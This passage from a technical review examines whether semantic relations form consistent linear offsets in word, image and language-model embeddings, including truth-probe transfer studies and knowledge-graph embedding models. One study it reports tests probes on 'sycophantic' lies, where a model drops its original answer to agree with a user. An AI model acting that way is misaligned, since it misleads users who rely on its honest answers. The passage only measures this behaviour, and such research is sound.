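An older theory, from Sanjeev Arora and colleagues (2016), assumed that word vectors spread evenly in all directions. Korchinski and colleagues object that the strongest patterns in the PMI table would then have equal eigenvalues, but in real text the eigenvalues vary widely. Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, adds that the theory predicts a relationship between a word's frequency and the length of its vector that real embeddings do not follow.

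The attribute model is the only one of the three main theories that derives a global offset from an assumption about language. But the Wikipedia tests measured accuracy, which is a poor guide to whether offsets are equal, and did not test whether attributes are independent. Real offsets are much less parallel than those in the noiseless model. Noise or interactions between attributes could explain the difference.

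### An illustration with interacting attributes

*Milk* is probably much more common near *cow* than near *bull*, but about as common near *actress* as near *actor*. If so, the effect of gender on the *milk* entries in the PMI table depends on whether the neighboring word refers to cattle, so the two attributes interact.

The following toy model is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from data. Each attribute k that a word has adds a vector v_k to its embedding. Each pair of attributes k and l that it has together adds a further vector u_kl. Giving a word the attribute k then produces the offset

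v_k + the sum of u_kl over the word's other attributes l.

If every u_kl is zero, the model is additive and the offset is v_k for every word. Otherwise, the offset depends on the word's other properties.

Suppose *man* is at (0, 0, 0) and the attributes female, royal and bovine add (4, 0, 0), (0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 6), respectively. Suppose also that combining female with royal adds a further (0, 3, 0), and combining female with bovine adds a further (−1, 0, 4).

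| Pair | Offset without interactions | Offset with interactions | Cosine with woman − man, with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| man, woman | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | 1.00 |
| king, queen | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 3, 0) | 0.80 |
| bull, cow | (4, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 4) | 0.60 |

The cosine between the royal and bovine offsets is only 0.48, but within each group the offset can be constant. If *prince* and *princess* differ from *king* and *queen* only by an attribute that does not interact with gender, their offset is also (4, 3, 0). The offset is therefore regional, and the attributes that interact with the one we change define the regions.

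The standard test would not reveal any of this, because it excludes the input words from the possible answers. Suppose we answer each question with the nearest of these six words by straight-line distance. The sum king − man + woman is (4, 5, 0), which is 3 units from *queen* and 4 from *king*, so the answer is *queen* with or without the exclusion. The sum bull − man + woman is (4, 0, 6), which is 4.12 units from *cow* but 4 from *bull*, so the answer is *cow* with the exclusion and *bull* without it. The interacting model therefore scores 100% on both questions under the standard test, just like the additive model.

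Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, analyze a similar model mathematically. Their images vary in shape and color, and they ask whether the offset from circle to square is the same for red and blue images. They split the average embedding of each class into a part for shape, a part for color and an interaction part, all at right angles to one another. One offset contains the shape part plus the interaction, and the other contains the shape part minus the interaction. If ν is the squared length of the interaction part divided by that of the shape part, the cosine between the offsets is

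(1 − ν) / (1 + ν).

The cosine is 1 without interaction and 0 when the interaction and shape parts are equally long. It falls to 0.5, the threshold for passing the first hurdle in the honest test, when ν is one third. At that point the interaction is 58% as long as the shape part, which is enough to make the arithmetic return its starting point.

Yang and colleagues also calculated how training changes the interaction in a simple linear network. The final cosine depends on the interaction in the inputs and in the targets that the network learns to produce. It reaches 1 if either has no interaction, so training can create a global offset from inputs that lack one. If ν is 0.25 in both, the final cosine is 0.6. In a convolutional network that they trained on images of three-dimensional shapes, the cosine leveled off well below 1. These networks learn from specified targets rather than from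 neighboring words, so the formula does not directly apply to word2vec.

Word embeddings may hide some interactions because they have a limited number of dimensions. An interaction that affects only a few words, such as royal titles, contributes little to the whole PMI table, so its pattern should be among the first that a small embedding drops. The offsets could then be more uniform than the word relationships in the text.

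### Attributes that are not switches

Some attributes, such as the month of the year, are cyclic rather than binary. Karkada and colleagues show that if the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them, the strongest patterns place the months on a circle. They found such circles in embeddings trained on Wikipedia. The step from January to February is then at right angles to the step from April to May, so a global "next month" offset should fail even without noise or interactions.

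Nested categories are another problem, as Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge. Nothing can be a mammal without being an animal, so we cannot flip "animal" and leave "mammal" alone. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses a different model for such words, in which words co-occur less the farther apart they are in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree of categories.

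For attributes that are switches, random errors that differ from pair to pair lower the cosine between two offsets by about the same amount whether or not the pairs come from the same region. Interactions lower it mainly when the pairs come from different regions. An average over all the pairs in a relation, such as the OCS, combines both effects, so we cannot tell from a low value which one is responsible.

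## Does the offset for a relation change from one region to another?

When attributes interact, the offset from male to female can be the same for all royals and for all cattle, but differ between the two groups. We can look for this pattern in real embeddings by estimating the offset separately in each region and comparing the estimates. Researchers began with words and their hypernyms, which are the names of broader categories. For example, *fish* is a hypernym of *goldfish*.

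### Early evidence from words

*Learning Semantic Hierarchies via Word Embeddings* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2014) compared offsets from words to their hypernyms in Chinese skip-gram embeddings. The offset from *prawn* to *shrimp* resembled the one from *goldfish* to *fish*, and the offset from *carpenter* to *laborer* resembled the one from *clown* to *actor*. But the *carpenter* offset was far from the *goldfish* offset. In a plot of the offsets, animals and occupations formed separate clusters.

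Fu and colleagues therefore stopped using a single offset. They sorted 15,247 word pairs into clusters by their offsets and fitted a separate matrix Φ to each cluster, so that Φx was close to the hypernym of x. A matrix is more flexible than an offset because the step from x to Φx can vary with x, but a single matrix still did worse than several on separate development data. The best version used 20 clusters for words and their immediate hypernyms, and five for more distant pairs such as *dragonfly* and *animal*, with *insect* between them.

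Clusters formed from the offsets themselves are weak evidence that the offset varies by region, but the better scores on new pairs suggest the clusters are probably not just an artifact. However, the method chooses a matrix using the offset between a word and its proposed hypernym, so it can check a proposed hypernym but cannot choose a matrix from the position of *goldfish* alone.

Later work on hypernyms also found no single offset. *Evaluating the Complementarity of Taxonomic Relation Extraction Methods Across Different Languages* (2018) describes how Pocostales averaged the offsets of 200 pairs and added the result to new words. Pocostales concluded that one average could not easily capture such a diverse relation. According to *Meaning Contracts* (2026), Park and colleagues more recently found a different regularity in language models, which encode hierarchical relations as right angles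 between concept vectors.

In *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation*, Nakashole and Flauger (2018) defined regions by location instead. They picked an English word, took all words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to it, and fitted a matrix that maps these words' embeddings to German ones. They then applied the map for the neighborhood of *multivitamins* to other neighborhoods. The scores below are the percentage of test words whose correct translation was among the ten closest German words.

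| Neighborhood | Cosine with *multivitamins* | *Multivitamins* map | Neighborhood's own map | One map for all | Cosine between the two local maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| multivitamins | 1.00 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 58.3 | 1.00 |
| antibiotic | 0.60 | 67.3 | 72.7 | 61.1 | 0.59 |
| disease | 0.45 | 59.2 | 73.4 | 69.3 | 0.31 |
| blowflies | 0.33 | 28.4 | 73.2 | 71.4 | 0.20 |
| dinosaur | 0.24 | 14.7 | 77.1 | 63.2 | 0.14 |
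| orchids | 0.19 | 19.3 | 78.0 | 73.7 | 0.20 |
| copenhagen | 0.11 | 31.2 | 67.4 | 38.5 | 0.15 |

Nakashole and Flauger conclude that no single linear map fits the whole space. The *multivitamins* map's failure on *dinosaur* does not prove this, because the map could fail there even if one matrix suited both neighborhoods. Words about vitamins differ mainly in some directions, so a map fitted to them is poorly constrained in the others.

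The map fitted to all the neighborhoods is a fairer comparison. In German, it did worse than the local map every time. In Portuguese and Swedish, the local maps led by at least 24 points in three neighborhoods of personal names, such as *gerardo* and *kristoffersen*. In the other 11, which mostly concerned biology and medicine, they led by at most 4.8 points and sometimes lost. One map therefore worked fairly well for related subjects but not for names.

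The maps also became less alike as the neighborhoods moved apart, partly because nearby neighborhoods overlap. *Antibiotic* lies within the neighborhood of *multivitamins*, so those two maps were probably trained on many of the same words. The study's matrices also map between two separately trained spaces, where an offset from an English word to a German one has no meaning.

### The same transition in different kinds of images

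Sonthalia and colleagues tested offsets directly in 46 vision encoders, models that turn images into embeddings. They covered ten concept families: number, age, type of object, and seven attributes such as cleanliness. The regimes for the transition from two to three were handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and dots, while those for clean to dirty included carpets, kitchens, pools and rooms.

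Images have no natural pairs like *France* and *Paris*. A handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 also differ in slant, stroke width and much else. Within each regime, Sonthalia and colleagues took equal numbers of images of each kind and matched them one to one to minimize the total distance between partners in the embedding space. They assumed that the closest images differ least in other respects.

Each match gives an offset Δₖ. Two averages then measure direction consistency (DC), one within a regime S and one from S to another regime S′:

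DC(S) = average over k of cos(Δₖ, the mean of the other offsets in S)

DC(S, S′) = average over t of cos(Δ′ₜ, the mean offset in S)

In the second formula, Δ′ₜ is an offset in S′.

As a baseline, Sonthalia and colleagues replaced the offsets being tested with differences between random pairs of images from all the regimes of the concept. They counted a DC as significant if a statistical test put it above this baseline with p < 0.05/m², where m is the number of regimes. Dividing by m² corrects for the m² tests run on each model for each concept. The fragmentation score is the share of the m(m − 1) cross-regime comparisons that fail this test. It is 0 if every direction transfers detectably to every other regime and 1 if no direction transfers detectably to any other regime.

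| Transition | Significant within regimes (%) | Significant across regimes (%) | Local–global correlation (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| two → three | 100.0 | 46.9 | 0.68 |
| clean → dirty | 99.5 | 51.8 | 0.59 |
| dry → wet | 97.8 | 18.3 | 0.52 |
| ancient → modern | 100.0 | 81.7 | 0.57 |
| bright → dark | 99.5 | 77.2 | 0.79 |
| cooked → raw | 97.8 | 44.7 | 0.51 |
| ripe → unripe | 100.0 | 68.5 | 0.38 |
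| foggy → sunny | 99.6 | 85.5 | 0.77 |
| dog → horse | 100.0 | 99.3 | 0.89 |
| young → old | 100.0 | 94.6 | 0.53 |

Nearly every model had a detectable direction within nearly every regime, but only about half of the cross-regime comparisons were significant. Sonthalia and colleagues call this combination fragmented linearity. It fits a regional offset, at least in direction. They suggest that objects and age transfer well because their visual cues stay the same. A horse has the same shape in a photo and a sketch, and both faces and hands wrinkle. A wet street and a wet dog presumably share far fewer visual cues.

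Overall, 52.2% of cross-regime comparisons were significant, but this share depends on the mix of concepts because attributes with many regimes supply more comparisons. The unweighted average of the ten percentages in the table is about 67%. Significance was also harder to reach for some concepts than for others. Each attribute had 30 images per class and regime, while object types had about 151, and concepts with more regimes had a stricter threshold. Still, small samples cannot explain all the nonsignificant results, since the concept "two to three" had 100 images per class and regime and only 46.9% of its comparisons were significant.

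### How far apart are the regional directions?

A significant DC can still be tiny. For a clearer picture, we can estimate the angle between the average directions of two regimes. Let u and u′ be the average directions in S and S′, as vectors of length 1. If the offsets in S′ have similar lengths, then

DC(S, S′) ≈ DC(S′) × (u · u′).

The first factor measures how much the individual offsets in S′ scatter around their own average. Dividing by it leaves the cosine between the two averages. For fingers and spheres in CLIP, this gives 0.25/0.72 = 0.35. The reverse comparison also gives 0.35 (0.26/0.74), so the approximation works well here.

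The next table gives the formula's results for the transition from two to three in five models. The supervised model learned to label images. MAE and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, MAE by filling in hidden parts. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions. The last two columns cover only the significant comparisons.

| Model | Mean DC within regimes | Significant cross-regime comparisons | DC across regimes | Cosine between average directions |
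|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.50 | 4 of 12 | 0.03–0.05 | 0.06–0.11 |
| MAE | 0.58 | 2 of 12 | 0.30–0.34 | 0.51–0.52 |
| DINOv3 | 0.54 | 6 of 12 | 0.08–0.12 | 0.16–0.24 |
| CLIP | 0.66 | 12 of 12 | 0.08–0.29 | 0.15–0.41 |
| SigLIP | 0.74 | 12 of 12 | 0.17–0.54 | 0.26–0.72 |

The supervised model has four almost unrelated directions for the same change. CLIP's directions are between about 66 and 81 degrees apart even though its fragmentation score is 0, so directions with a score of 0 share something but need not be the same. If the steps had equal lengths, only one of the 60 cross-regime comparisons in these five models would meet the 60-degree condition for moving past the starting point. That comparison applies SigLIP's direction from two to three dots to spheres.

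For cleanliness, the supervised model failed 11 of 12 cross-regime comparisons and CLIP failed one. Training on captions is a likely reason for CLIP's advantage, because people use the words *three* and *dirty* for very different scenes. But the models also differ in their training images, and DINOv3, which was trained without captions, passed half of the number comparisons.

Across all 46 models, those with stronger local linearity tended to have stronger global linearity. In the table of transitions, Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree and is 1 if they agree completely, is 0.68 for the transition from two to three. So if we pick two models at random, the one with the higher DC within regimes also has the higher DC across them about 84% of the time. Sonthalia and colleagues interpret this as a trend toward representations that don't depend on the regime, though they do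 not claim that one kind of linearity causes the other.

The correlation makes the evidence for convergence look stronger than it is. By the formula above, DC across regimes rises whenever the offsets in the target regime scatter less, even if the angle between the average directions stays the same. A model with less scattered offsets would therefore score higher on both measures. The angles are better evidence, and they do shrink from the supervised model to CLIP and SigLIP.

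Sonthalia and colleagues also used each direction to classify images in another regime. Accuracy was higher in models with more global linearity, with τ between 0.53 and 0.77 for the three transitions they plotted. They needed five images of each class from the new regime to place the dividing line, because the transferred direction does not determine where a boundary lies, such as the one between two and three.

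### What the matching and the choice of regimes could distort

The matching cannot have created the differences between regimes. Each image has exactly one partner, so the offsets always add up to the sum of the 3s minus the sum of the 2s, and their average direction is the same under any matching. The matching does change their scatter. Close partners differ less in style, so the matching raises DC both within and across regimes.

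The high rate of significance within regimes is less impressive than it looks, because the random pairs in the baseline do not go from two to three. A regime therefore passes if its 3s differ from its 2s on average in any respect, and a model that only distinguishes the shapes of the two digits would pass. The size of the DC is more informative. The supervised model's average of 0.50 is close to the figure for inflection in word2vec, where the average offset has a cosine of about 0.53 with the offset of a pair left out of that average. However, the matching helped the image pairs, while the word pairs came from a dictionary of real relations.

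The choice of regimes affects the result more. Going from two to three adds an object to a picture of dots or spheres, but it replaces one shape with another in handwritten digits. Dots and spheres have the closest directions in all five models, so their shared direction may represent "more objects" or "more of the picture covered" rather than the number three. This does not explain the similarity between digits and fingers, whose average directions have a cosine of about 0.35 in CLIP and 0.45 in SigLIP.

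MAE fragments numbers badly, yet its cleanliness directions for kitchens and rooms have a cosine of about 0.88. Dirty kitchens and dirty rooms may simply look alike, for example because both are cluttered. The more similar the regimes a study compares, the less fragmentation it would report. The percentages therefore describe these models on these images, not the share of concepts that are global.

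There are also no images between the regimes, so it is unclear from the data whether each region has its own offset or the offset turns gradually along a curve.

### Truth directions in language models

Text often names the concept that images leave implicit, so directions might transfer better in language models. Most recent tests concern truth. Researchers train a linear probe, which takes the inner product of the model's internal state with a weight vector (the "truth direction") and classifies a statement as true if the result is high enough. They then apply the probe to statements from another domain. They usually report the AUC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one gets 0.

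Probe transfer is a weaker test than comparing offsets. A probe can transfer perfectly even if the offset from false to true statements is twice as long in the new domain or points in a partly different direction, provided true statements still score higher than false ones.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that truth directions transfer across datasets. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares some of their results with those of a classifier that uses only the wording of the statements. After training on statements that one number is larger than another, the wording classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong. The published probes were right 7% of the time in Llama-2-13B and 55% in Llama-2-70B. Both scored higher than the wording classifier, but the 13B probe's answers were almost completely reversed and the 70B probe's accuracy was close to chance.

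Negation causes the same kind of reversal. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on positive statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B and all six with the instruction-tuned 70B model. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. Global linearity was similarly stronger in some vision models. However, the probing study counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low standard.

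Bao and colleagues also tested each model at a single layer, one of the successive stages of its processing. For Llama-3.1-8B, they used layer 12 in the base version and layer 13 in the instruction-tuned one. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that results depend heavily on the layer. In the instruction-tuned version, a probe for the truth of statements like "The city of Paris is in France" almost always scored false negated statements above true ones in layers 4 to 10, but handled negated statements well in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues describe layer 12 as a point of transition. Some of the apparent effect of capability could therefore come from the choice of layer.

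How similar two sets of statements are in subject does not predict well whether a probe will transfer between them. At layer 25, Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on simple sums such as 37 + 15 = 52, and it separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUC of 0.96. But a probe trained on statements that count two cities reached only 0.57 on statements that count five. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the activations did distinguish true from false five-city statements, but along a different direction. The longer statements take more steps to check but also contain more words, and the experiment does not fully separate these two possible explanations for the poor transfer.

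The prompt can change the direction too. When Poulis and colleagues added the question "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the new truth directions were almost at right angles to the old ones. *Representations in Motion* (2026) cites work by Lampinen and colleagues in which linear directions changed dramatically during a conversation. Regions in a language model may therefore be defined by how a question is asked as well as by its subject.

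### One general truth direction or a sum of several?

The most direct disagreement is between two studies that each compared many domains. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) asked models questions from seven datasets and trained probes to tell the models' right answers from their wrong ones. Probes trained on one set of general-knowledge questions also worked on others, but probes mostly failed to transfer between general knowledge and biology or mathematics. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine below 0.5, but "orthogonal" is too strong for some pairs, because random directions in a space with 3,584 dimensions would rarely have a cosine above 0.04.

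Azizian and colleagues then trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh. For every dataset, accuracy was substantially lower than that of a probe trained on that dataset. The best combination they found of the other six truth directions also fell short.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) used statements instead of the model's own answers, covering five kinds of truth: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes for any one kind transferred well to the others. But the same probes failed, with AUCs of about 0.55, on "sycophantic" lies, where the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user, and on an "expectation-inverted" test.

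In the expectation-inverted test, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counts as a lie. A probe trained on this test scored 0.28 on ordinary statements. This score does not show that the truth direction reversed, because Ying and colleagues had reversed the labels, and a probe that partly tracked factual truth should therefore score below 0.5.

One study probes for false statements in prompts, and the other for wrong answers from the model. A false statement can contradict what the model has learned, while a wrong answer may come from a failed calculation or a lack of knowledge. A probe for wrong answers may detect uncertainty more than falsehood, and signs of uncertainty could well differ between biology and arithmetic.

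Ying and colleagues also object to comparing directions by ordinary cosine, because it treats all dimensions equally, including thousands along which the data hardly vary and a probe's weights are therefore largely noise. They use a version that weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it. It predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine). This measure is essentially the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe already classifies those data almost perfectly, any probe that agrees with it must also do well, so the near-perfect prediction is less surprising than it seems. But the objection is sound, and low cosines between probes are weaker evidence for regional directions than failed transfer is.

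Ying and colleagues found that one probe trained on all the domains together, including sycophantic lies, worked well on each domain. They infer that a general truth direction exists even where transfer between single domains fails. This result does not contradict the failures Azizian and colleagues found, because their training data left out the seventh dataset.

A probe can work in every domain without representing anything common to them all. Suppose that truth moves the internal state along (1, 0) in one domain and (0, 1) in another. These directions are at right angles, so a probe along either one fails in the other domain. But a probe along (1, 1) separates true from false in both, with a cosine of 0.71 to each direction. Its direction is the sum of two regional offsets, and there is no global offset in this example. In support of this account, Azizian and colleagues found that a probe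 trained on all seven datasets did about as well as the sum of seven separate probes.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar contrast. A probe trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, had an AUC of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, a test of invented answers. A probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The absolute cosine between the two probes' directions was 0.08. Training on more than one dataset improved transfer to other question sets in all five instruction-tuned models.

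To look for both kinds of direction, Ying and colleagues removed the general directions from the internal states and trained new probes on what remained. These probes still worked in their own domains but performed near chance in others, so general and specific directions can coexist. They then added each kind of direction to Llama-8B's internal states while it answered factual questions. Most domain-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, while the general direction slightly reduced it. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones. The test favored the specific directions, because many of them came from factual statements and the questions were factual too.

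### Sentiment across genres and tones

Sentiment transfers better than truth in the studies so far. *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average embedding of negative sentences from that of positive ones, then scores new sentences by how far they lie along this direction. It uses three collections: literary texts in English and Danish, a mix of genres from letters to travel guides, and Facebook posts. The table gives the rank correlation between these scores and human ratings.

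| Tested on | Direction from literature | Direction from mixed genres | Direction from Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Mixed genres | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Facebook | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Using a direction from another collection lowers the correlation by at most 0.04, even though the texts date from 1798 to 2013 and cover a wide range of styles. However, the study used only one embedding model, trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together in many languages. The ranking also depends only on position along the direction, so the correlations do not show whether the step from negative to positive has the same length everywhere.

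*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports transfer between text, images, sound and brain recordings, with an AUC of at least 0.70 in all 12 combinations. This is weaker evidence for a shared direction than it appears, because the method constructs a separate sentiment axis for each medium and transfers only the rule for turning a position on the axis into a probability.

In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to write positive and negative versions of 221 events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation. Each event appeared in four tones, including formal and casual, and for four audiences, including specialists and children. They computed the offset from negative to positive in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, then averaged the offsets from the training events into one sentiment direction.

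On new events, the average offset over the four tones, or over the four audiences, had a median cosine of 0.953 to 0.975 with this direction. These averages make the offset look more global than it is, because averaging hides most of the variation. The shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical individual offset, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.41 to 0.55. Because each average combines four tones, the high cosines also do not show that formal and casual texts share a direction.

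After removing the shared direction, Du and colleagues could still identify the tone or audience from the rest of the offset more often than with shuffled labels, so the remainder was not just noise. When they added the tone-specific parts to Llama's internal state as it generated text, the new texts were judged closer to the intended tone in 92.8% of blind comparisons, and 98.7% of the texts kept the requested sentiment.

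This fits a shared sentiment direction with smaller changes for each tone. But the pairs may have differed in tone as well as sentiment. If the positive version of an enthusiastic text was more enthusiastic than the negative one, the offset between them would include some enthusiasm, and adding it would change the tone even if sentiment had the same direction everywhere.

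## Which relations cannot be one fixed step?

Whether truth or sentiment has a single offset depends on the model and could change with different training. For some other relations, no training can produce a single offset without giving different items the same embedding. Short proofs show that if one offset led from every person to their spouse, from every day to the next or from every city to its state, different people, days or cities would have to share an embedding. These proofs don't rule out every fixed rule. A rotation, for example, can treat every pair alike and still produce offsets that point in different directions.

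### What the algebra rules out

Suppose that b* = b + r holds exactly for every pair in a relation.

- A symmetric relation holds in both directions. If Ann is married to Bob, then Bob = Ann + r and Ann = Bob + r. Together these give Ann = Ann + 2r, so r = 0 and the two embeddings are identical.
- A cycle returns to its starting point. Seven steps of "next day" lead from Monday to Monday, so 7r = 0 and all seven days coincide.
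- A transitive relation allows shortcuts. A goldfish is a kind of fish, a fish is a kind of animal, and a goldfish is also a kind of animal. Two steps must equal one step, so 2r = r and again r = 0.
- A many-to-one relation gives several first members the same partner. If Chicago + r = Illinois and Springfield + r = Illinois, then Chicago = Springfield. A one-to-many relation forces the second members together in the same way.

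Allowing small errors does not make a fixed step work for these relations. Suppose b + r misses b* by at most ε for every pair. If the pairs form a cycle of any length, such as the cycle of two in a married couple, adding up the steps around it shows that the length of r is at most ε, so the allowed error is at least as large as the step. In a many-to-one relation, first members that share a second member can lie at most 2ε apart.

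If a list gives each pair of a symmetric relation in only one order, the offsets from *hot* to *cold* and from *wet* to *dry* could be parallel, since the proof applies only when the reversed pairs are included too. But if the order is arbitrary, some offsets point one way along a shared line and some the other, and their cosines average near zero. This may partly explain why dictionary relations, which include opposites, had an offset concentration score of only .031 in word2vec.

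### Knowledge graphs as a test case

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (Lil Wayne, born in, New Orleans). *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, 2013) introduced TransE, which learns one vector for each entity and one vector r for each relation. Training moves head + r closer to the tail in true facts than in corrupted ones, where a random entity replaces the head or the tail. This rewards offsets directly, whereas word2vec produces them as a by-product, so TransE is a more favorable test of whether one fixed step can represent a relation.

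Bordes and colleagues tested TransE on FB15k, which has 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations from Freebase. For each held-out fact, they removed the head or the tail and ranked all entities as replacements, ignoring other known correct answers. The correct entity ranked in the top ten 47.1% of the time, compared with 6.3% when every r was set to zero, which amounts to Linzen's nearest-neighbor control. A fixed step therefore helped a lot, even though only about a quarter of the relations were one-to-one.

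For many-to-one relations, TransE put the right tail in the top ten 66.7% of the time but the right head only 18.2% of the time. The task itself probably accounts for much of this gap, because it is easier to name a musician's birthplace than to pick out one musician born in a given city. Heads crowding together could also produce such a gap, but Structured Embeddings, an older model that transforms heads and tails with matrices and does not have to crowd them, had almost the same one (68.3% and 17.2%).

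Comparing different models on the same task is more informative. *Knowledge Graph Embedding by Translating on Hyperplanes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) pointed out TransE's trouble with such relations and proposed TransH. TransH projects the entities onto a flat surface specific to the relation before taking the step, so two cities need to coincide only in that projection. In *RotatE* (2019), Sun, Deng and colleagues retrained TransE with a method that gives more weight to the corrupted facts with the best scores. They compared it with ComplEx, which scores a triple by multiplying complex numbers and does not send each head to a single point, and with their own RotatE, which replaces the step with a rotation. The table gives the percentage of right entities that each model ranked in the top ten on FB15k.

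| Model | Heads, one-to-one | Heads, many-to-one | Tails, one-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE, original | 43.7 | 18.2 | 19.7 |
| TransH | 66.8 | 28.7 | 39.8 |
| TransE, retrained | 89.4 | 56.7 | 67.1 |
| RotatE | 92.2 | 60.2 | 71.3 |
| ComplEx | 93.9 | 69.2 | 82.3 |

TransE's steps and RotatE's rotations are both reversible, so neither can send two different heads to exactly the same tail. This limit cannot explain most of TransE's original failure on many-to-one heads, because retraining tripled its score. Ranking doesn't require an exact match, and many different heads can lie near one target point. The remaining gap is consistent with the limit, since TransE and RotatE trail ComplEx by 9 to 15 points where several entities share a partner, but by only 2 to 5 points on one-to-one relations.

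### Replacing the step with a rotation

In RotatE, an embedding is a list of complex numbers, each of which is a point in its own plane. A relation turns each plane by a fixed angle:

tailᵢ = headᵢ · e^(iθᵢ).

A symmetric relation needs only rotations of 0 and 180 degrees, because making either turn twice leads back to the start. Spouses, for example, can lie on opposite sides of the origin. When Sun and colleagues plotted the angles a trained model had learned for the relation *similar to*, they found only these two values. Rotations can also represent a cycle of seven, using angles that are multiples of 360/7 degrees.

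Symmetric relations are common in WN18RR, a set of facts about words. On this dataset, RotatE had a mean reciprocal rank of .476 (1 means the right entity always came first), while TransE had .226, and .223 when retrained. On FB15k-237, where Sun and colleagues consider chains of relations more important, the retrained TransE almost matched RotatE, at .332 against .338. The retrained TransE had only 50 dimensions on WN18RR, but a 50-dimensional version still reached .298 on FB15k-237, so size is unlikely to explain why RotatE scored about twice as high on WN18RR.

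Results on WN18, an older version of the word data, suggest how TransE fails. TransE ranked the right entity in the top three 88.8% of the time but first only 11.3% of the time, probably because the ranking includes the head as a candidate. When r is close to zero, the nearest entity to head + r is the head, just as the word analogy test mostly returns b when the input words are allowed as answers.

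The next table compares three rules: one vector for the whole relation, one direction with a positive length that can differ between pairs, and one rotation.

| Relation | One vector | One direction | One rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric (*spouse of*) | partners coincide | partners coincide | possible |
| Cycle (*next day*) | all members coincide | all members coincide | possible |
| Transitive (*kind of*) | all members coincide | possible along a line | all members coincide |
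| Many-to-one (*city in*) | first members coincide | first members lie on one line | first members coincide |

Letting the lengths vary does not help with symmetric relations or cycles, because positive multiples of r never add up to zero. It does help with transitive relations. If *fish* lies in the direction r from *goldfish* and *animal* lies in the same direction from *fish*, then *animal* also lies in that direction from *goldfish*, only farther away.

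Neither fixed steps nor RotatE's rotations can represent the order in which relations apply. Adding r₁ and then r₂ leads to the same point as adding r₂ and then r₁, and rotating a plane by two angles also gives the same result in either order. A married woman's "mother's husband" and "husband's mother" would therefore have the same embedding, although the first is usually her father and the second is her mother-in-law.

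Sun and colleagues also prove that RotatE can imitate TransE. When a point on a circle of radius C turns by an angle θ, the straight-line distance between its start and end is 2C sin(θ/2). If the circle grows while the angle shrinks, so that Cθ stays the same, the arc straightens and this distance approaches Cθ. A fixed step can thus approximate a short arc of a very large circle well.

### When a pair has several relations

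Each word pair has only one offset, so comparing two relations by the cosine between their offsets gives the same result whichever pair comes first. Chen and colleagues tested whether people's judgments are also unaffected by order. They showed about 1,000 people one word pair, then another, and asked how similar the two relations were on a scale from 1 to 7. Of 500 comparisons, 77 received significantly different ratings in the two orders, compared with about 25 expected by chance.

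For example, *angry* and *smile* followed by *exhausted* and *run* received an average rating of 4.76, but the opposite order averaged 2.36. Chen and colleagues suggest that people who see *angry* and *smile* first think of something an angry person does not want to do, which also fits an exhausted person and running. People who see *exhausted* and *run* first may think that running causes exhaustion, but smiling does not cause anger. A measure that treats the two offsets alike cannot reproduce this effect in any embedding. However, most of the comparisons showed no clear order effect.

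Equality of offsets is also transitive, so if one pair has the same offset as a second, and the second has the same offset as a third, the first and third must match. Chen and colleagues wrote twelve sets of three pairs for which this should fail, such as *nurse* and *patient*, *mother* and *baby*, and *frog* and *tadpole*. A nurse cares for a patient as a mother does for a baby, and a tadpole is a frog's young as a baby is a mother's, but a patient is not a nurse's young. Sixty people rated the two good analogies in each set at 5.44 and 5.43 on average, and the bad one at 2.99. In word2vec and GloVe, the three kinds of analogy did not differ significantly.

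Chen and colleagues conclude that the ratings violate the triangle inequality, which says that the distance from the first pair to the third cannot exceed the sum of the other two distances. They add that better embeddings could not fix this. For the average ratings, that conclusion depends on how we turn ratings into distances. If the distance is 7 minus the rating, then 4.01 exceeds 1.56 + 1.57. But if we rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and treat them as cosines, they correspond to angles of about 42, 42 and 71 degrees, and three offsets can have these angles between them.

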